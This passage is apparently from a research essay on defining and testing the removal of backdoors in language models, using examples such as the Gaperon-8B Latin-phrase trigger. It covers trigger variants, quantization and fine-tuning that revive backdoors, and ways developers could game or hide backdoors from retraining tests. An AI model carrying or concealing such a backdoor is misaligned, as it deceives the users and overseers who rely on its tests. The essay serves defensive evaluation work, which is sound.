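*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognize a trigger as it arrives. In its game, the attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. The trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker must supply a backdoored function f* from the same class that differs from f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must tell which it received.

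The random draw has to come after the choice of f. Otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

When computing power is unlimited, the defender's best probability of winning falls short of 1 by roughly ε times the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the shortfall is on the order of 0.1%.

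The defender wins by learning the function from the suspect model's answers on random inputs, predicting the answer for the input in question, and raising an alarm if the model's answer differs. With 10,000 random inputs and the same ε, the chance that any of their answers is corrupted is at most 1%. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote.

A defender with limited computing power can win for every efficiently learnable class. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, defending takes only as long as evaluating one tree, which is faster than learning it. But under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient defender can win for the class of all circuits of moderate size, and because neural networks can imitate such circuits, no efficient defense works for every network.

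### Closeness to a correct function

Both theories treat a backdoor as a departure from a reference function, which is the original f for Christiano and colleagues and a clean model for Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues. Neither requires a training history or a recognizable mark in the weights. An undetectable backdoor therefore still counts as one, and for some tasks a defender can provably neutralize it. This is a good reason to define removal as closeness to a correct function.

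A definition that requires only closeness on average is too weak, because f* already agrees with f on nearly all inputs. If one passage in a million contains the Latin phrase, a model that always switches to French after it can agree with a clean model on 99.9999% of passages. The definition has to require agreement on the triggered inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this in one version of their standard by limiting how much the two models' predictions can differ on every input.

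Unlike an arithmetic problem with one correct answer, an English passage has many acceptable continuations, so the reference for Gaperon-8B would have to be the range of responses that clean models give. An engineer can check the model against that range for the Latin phrase, but not for every possible phrase.

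## Removal defined by behavior under specified probes

One definition treats a backdoor as removed when the model passes a behavioral probe, meaning a specified test of what the model does. Engineers can use this definition even when they cannot test every phrase, because they can still say exactly which tests the model passed.

### Four choices

Somebody who makes such a claim has to choose four things:

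- a set K of triggers to try, and a source of passages to put them in
- a set M of modifications that somebody may make to the model before the test, with a budget that limits them, such as a number of training examples
- a scoring rule s, which gives 1 if a response shows the backdoor behavior and 0 if it doesn't
- a tolerated rate τ

Write m(w) for the weights after modification m, and let M always include leaving the model alone. A model with weights w is cleared relative to these choices if, for every trigger k in K and every modification m in M,

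Pr[s = 1 | m(w), x + k] ≤ τ

The probability is over both the choice of passage x and the random sampling of the response. In a modest version of the definition for the Latin phrase, K contains only that phrase, no modifications are allowed, a French continuation scores 1, and τ is 0.5%.

The weights determine whether a model is cleared, without any need for the training history, provided that the tester specifies each modification completely, including the random seed of any further training. A model cleared on a list of triggers and modifications is also cleared on any part of that list, but a model cleared on only part of it may fail on the rest.

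### Scoring a response

Testers often score responses by looking for an exact string. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, the test for one backdoor searches the output for "MY NAME IS BOB", and the test for another requires the whole output to be in capitals. A repaired model that wrote "I am called Bob", or wrote in all capitals except one lowercase letter, would score zero.

Critics of the attack success rate object to exact matching most strongly when the backdoor makes a model refuse. Suppose an attacker trains a model to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" after a trigger, and after a repair the model responds to the trigger with "We are sorry. We cannot help with that". The reply no longer matches exactly, so the tester records the backdoor as removed, even though the model still refuses.

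A better score compares the model's responses with and without the trigger. Suppose a model normally answers 70 of 100 ordinary questions well. After the repair, with the trigger present, it gives the original refusal 5 times, a reworded refusal 60 times and a good answer 35 times. The exact-match rate is only 5%, but the trigger still halves the number of good answers, a loss of 1 − 35/70 = 50%. An engineer who picks the repair with the lowest exact-match rate may choose the one that changes the wording of the refusals most. The comparison would also catch the failure described earlier, in which the Latin phrase starts producing German instead of French.

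Some behaviors have no fixed wording. Khilar gives the example of a model that agrees with the user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The scorer has to check each answer against the suggestion in its prompt.

The score also depends on how the tester generates responses. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. If the first word has a 45% probability of being a particular French word and a 55% probability of being a particular English one, greedy decoding starts every response in English, while sampling from these probabilities would start about 45% of responses in French.

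Scoring can also make a hidden ability look larger than it is. The post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and then seemed to regain it. A multiple-choice test counted all the recovered answers as recovered knowledge, but only 40% to 47% looked genuine on closer reading. The others came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

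### How low the rate has to be

A tolerated rate of zero is too strict if a model shows the behavior even without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. With one planted backdoor, LLaDA-8B complied with 89% of harmful test prompts when they contained the trigger and 18% when they did not. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's own compliance, so a repair that brought the triggered rate down to 18% would remove the backdoor's whole effect, although the model would still be unsafe for a different reason.

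For other behaviors, the natural rate is zero. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes models that learned in pre-training to write an attacker's payload when given certain tasks. The researchers also put one clean model of each size through the same training, and these models had an attack success rate of 0.0% in every test.

The same paper shows why τ must specify whether it applies to a single response or to a set of attempts. On one set of test prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models wrote the payload in at most 0.02% of responses. When the tester drew 32 responses per prompt and counted a prompt if any of them contained the payload, the rate was up to 0.7%, close to what independent attempts would give (1 − 0.9998³² is about 0.6%). Likewise, if a triggered prompt produces the payload in 0.3% of responses, an attacker has about a 9% chance of at least one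 success in 32 independent attempts.

### Which triggers to include

Kulumba and colleagues tested the three words of the Latin phrase in all six possible orders on Gaperon-8B. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, between 96.2% and 96.6% in four of the others, and 69.8% when fully reversed. When they broke up the words by scrambling the nine tokens, the model favored French on 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. They suggest that the early attention heads first assemble each word, which requires its tokens in the right order, and then combine the three words in a way that depends little on their order.

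A tester who tried only the original order could therefore conclude that the backdoor was gone from a model that still switched to French after the other five. In this case K should contain at least the six orders. Testing every order of the nine tokens is also feasible, since there are at most 362,880.

Other models respond to a narrower range of triggers. Fu and Gao report an average attack success rate of 5.4% over 20 suffixes for a poisoned Qwen model with 3 billion weights, although the exact trigger worked every time. A single suffix that always works is enough to bring the average over 20 suffixes to 5%. The definition therefore requires a low rate for every trigger in K, rather than a low average over K.

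The wording around the trigger can also matter. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested language models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Simple rewording of the questions, or putting five worked examples before them, could raise the models' accuracy more than tenfold.

### What a thousand clean results show

Suppose a tester adds the Latin phrase to 1,000 random passages and never gets French. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n clean results is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples above 30, to doctors who read reports of operations without complications. Fu and Gao, who saw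 no successful attacks on 1,000 prompts after their projection, used a slightly different formula and reported an upper limit of 0.38%.

These limits assume that the tests are independent. Fu and Gao built their 1,000 prompts from 50 instructions and 20 suffixes. If an attack's success depends mainly on the instruction, the effective sample size is closer to 50 than 1,000, and the upper limit rises toward 3/50, or 6%. Fu and Gao allowed for this when they tested whether the drop was statistically significant, but the 0.38% figure treats the prompts as independent.

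More importantly, the limit holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled, which here means this phrase in passages like these, so it doesn't apply to other phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, less than half the size of Gaperon's, gives 50,000⁹ or about 2 × 10⁴² possible nine-token triggers. A tester who tried 1,000 random ones without seeing a switch could conclude that fewer than 0.3% of all possible triggers work, but that could still be as many as 6 × 10³⁹. If exactly one string works, the chance that the tester tried it is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

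A thousand tests are good evidence of whether a model still responds to a trigger phrase if the tester knows the phrase, but almost no evidence if the tester has to guess it.

### Changes that people make after the test

Many people who download a model quantize it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Fu and Gao tested a poisoned Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights at two levels of precision. The attack success rate over 20 suffixes averaged 6.7% at 16 bits and 34.2% at 4 bits, and the rate for the exact trigger was 50% at 16 bits and 100% at 4 bits. Their projection brought the average to 0% at both levels. But a result from testing only the 16-bit version of a model may not hold for the 4-bit version.

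Customers also fine-tune models on their own data. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all the performance a model had lost through unlearning. An engineer could test for a backdoor the same way, by fine-tuning the repaired Gaperon-8B on ordinary English text and then trying the Latin phrase again. Ordinary text would not teach a clean model to answer the phrase in French, so if the French came back, it would have to come from something the repair had left behind.

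### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining on the backdoor itself is a harsher test, but the result is harder to interpret. If French returns after a few poisoned passages, the passages may have uncovered something the repair had hidden, or may have taught the switch from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates these explanations when a model is supposed to have forgotten facts.

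They begin by defining what it means to remove information from weights. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the information if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Like (ε, δ)-unlearning, this is a condition on the method, because it compares what would have happened under different answers. A test on a single model can give strong evidence that the condition fails, but it cannot prove that the condition holds.

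For the test, the developers choose independent facts, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest. They make the model unlearn all the facts and split them at random into two groups, T and V. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Since T contains no information about V, a model that regains the facts in V must have kept them in its weights.

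Deeb and Roger applied this to Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, which they tuned to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. T had 628 facts and V had 157. For facts from pre-training, such as the years of major events, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy on V that the original model reached after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, to check that the facts in V could not be inferred from T. Its accuracy on V was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

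The test can also detect deliberately hidden knowledge. The researchers trained the birthdays into a model by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the held-out birthdays to 83%.

Unlearning worked better when the model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, with two of the three methods keeping the recovery rate below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes more superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, and they recommend testing unlearning on information learned in pre-training. This could matter for backdoors too, since many experiments plant triggers by fine-tuning, whereas Gaperon-8B learned the Latin phrase in pre-training.

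Deeb and Roger also warn that the test does not guarantee removal. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on T might uncover only T.

A single backdoor is hard to test this way because it has no independent parts to hold out. If a tester retrains on some passages with the Latin phrase and tests on others, the training passages teach the link that the test measures. A tester could hold out whole backdoors instead. After repairing both of Gaperon's triggers, the tester could retrain on the German phrase alone and see whether the French one starts working again. The tester would also need to train a clean model in the same way as a control, because the German passages might teach a model to switch language after any odd phrase. With eight planted backdoors, as in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, the tester could revive four and test the other four.

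### Same outputs, different responses to training

The result of a retraining test depends on more than the model's current behavior. In the rescaled ReLU example, a · ReLU(bx) gives the same outputs for (a, b) = (4, 1) as for (2, 2). Suppose an output of 4 at x = 1 stands for normal behavior and 5 for the backdoor. We train each network for one step towards 5, with a squared loss and a step size of 0.01. The gradient is 2(4 − 5)b for a and 2(4 − 5)a for b.

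| Starting weights | Output before | Weights after one step | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4 | (4.02, 1.08) | 4.34 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | (2.04, 2.04) | 4.16 |

No test of the original outputs could tell the two networks apart, yet the first moves about twice as far towards the backdoor.

Large language models also allow rescaling, though not across the smoother activation functions that many of them use. The attention blocks of Llama-style models such as Gaperon-8B multiply by two matrices, called value and output, with no activation function between them, so an engineer can double one and halve the other without changing what the model writes. The two versions would generally respond differently to the same further training.

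Whether a model resists reactivation depends on its weights and can't be determined from its present behavior alone. Models with identical weights respond identically to the same training recipe, but models with different weights may respond differently even if their outputs always matched before training. Once M includes training, a definition based on behavior is therefore also a claim about the weights. Such a definition doesn't identify which part of the weights contains the backdoor, and it still doesn't depend on the model's training history.

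### When a test would convict a clean model

Retraining tests need a limit on training, because any model will learn a backdoor with enough of it. In Fu and Gao's main comparison, every model, including the clean base model, had an attack success rate of 100% by the third epoch of training on five poisoned examples. All of them would have failed a definition with a budget of three epochs and a low τ.

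Removal can be tested by comparing the repaired model with a clean one. For every trigger and modification, the repaired model's attack success rate should exceed the clean model's rate after the same modification by no more than a set margin. The modifications must be small enough that the clean model stays mostly unaffected, because if both models reach 100%, the comparison can't show whether the repair left any of the backdoor behind.

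The control also has to receive the same mixture of data as the model being tested, or the comparison is meaningless. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show that the behavior goes with the trigger and not with the task in general, which the poisoned examples alone leave ambiguous. A clean model that does not learn a backdoor from five poisoned passages alone might therefore learn it from the same five passages mixed with a thousand ordinary ones.

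Searching for inputs can cause the same problem as training. Min and colleagues trained a small network to alter pictures slightly so that a trigger would work again on a repaired image classifier, whose weights they left unchanged. Their first version also fooled clean models. They suspected that it was finding ordinary adversarial examples, which are small input changes that cause mistakes in almost any classifier. They then added a penalty for fooling a reference model. Because a defender may not have a clean model, they used one repaired with full knowledge of the trigger as the reference. Without such a reference, a tester who searches hard enough will find apparent backdoors in almost any classifier, including clean ones.

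### When the test becomes a target

Once a test decides whether a model counts as repaired, developers have an incentive to optimize for that test. The crudest way is to fine-tune on the passages the tester will use, and a subtler way is to slow down further training without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tried their retraining test on a model protected by RepNoise, a method that makes a model harder to fine-tune on harmful material. After searching a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, they recovered accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model, though a tester who tried only one learning rate might have judged the model repaired.

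Rescaling the weights could also influence a retraining test. The extreme case is the conversion by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, described earlier, that stops a network from changing under gradient descent. If a repair only hid a backdoor, the converted model would still pass every retraining test based on gradient descent.

Testers can set a budget without naming the exact attack. Deeb and Roger define the goal of unlearning as the lowest accuracy that the developer can guarantee against the best attack, averaged over random splits into T and V. To test a backdoor repair, the tester would choose the learning rate, data mixture and passages after the developer hands over the model, within limits that both sides know. This makes the test harder to game, but the result then depends partly on the tester's skill. Testing a clean model in the same way shows how much of the result is due to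 the attack.

### Evidence and the fact it supports

A more basic objection is that defining removal by tests confuses evidence of removal with removal itself. A model can pass every specified probe and still have the backdoor, just as a patient can have a negative blood test and still be ill.

The objection is partly right. The condition at the start of this section concerns the true probability of French after each trigger in K. The 1,000 passages only estimate that probability, so the tester can be wrong about whether a model is cleared on K. But a model cleared on K may still switch to French after some phrase outside K, and most people would say it has a backdoor.

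Lengthening K does not solve this, because no feasible list covers all inputs. Success on one trigger also does not reliably show that others have been removed. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes an attack on a retriever, the component that chooses documents for an AI search system. As a defense, the researchers planted a second backdoor and then unlearned it, hoping that the original would disappear too. On 512 training examples, their trigger brought up its target document 100% of the time after planting and 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor remained. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports that removing one backdoor from its language models did suppress some of the others. Given these differing results, a defender cannot tell in advance which to expect.

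Alternatively, we can define removal over all inputs and treat probe results as evidence. A model is free of a backdoor for a given behavior if, for every string k up to a stated length, adding k to the input raises the rate of that behavior by at most a stated margin more than it does in clean models. The comparison is needed because "please continue in French" also makes a clean model switch to French. Given the clean models, the weights determine whether a model meets this definition. Often nobody can work out whether it does, and the results on undetectable backdoors show that for some networks no efficient inspector could.

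This seems the better definition of removal because it allows for a backdoor that every available test has missed. It also explains why some evidence deserves more weight. Testing the known phrase in a thousand passages nearly settles whether the backdoor has been removed for that phrase, but testing a thousand random strings provides little evidence about other phrases. A reliable record that no training text linked a rare phrase to French is evidence about phrases that no one has tried.

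Removal relative to specified probes is still the claim that an engineer can honestly make. For Gaperon-8B, the engineer might report that the Latin phrase, in any word order, produced no French in 3,000 independent passages per order, at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision. The engineer might add that the model learned the switch from a stated set of poisoned passages no faster than a clean model did. Someone who only runs the model needs the first result, and a company that lets its customers fine-tune it needs both.
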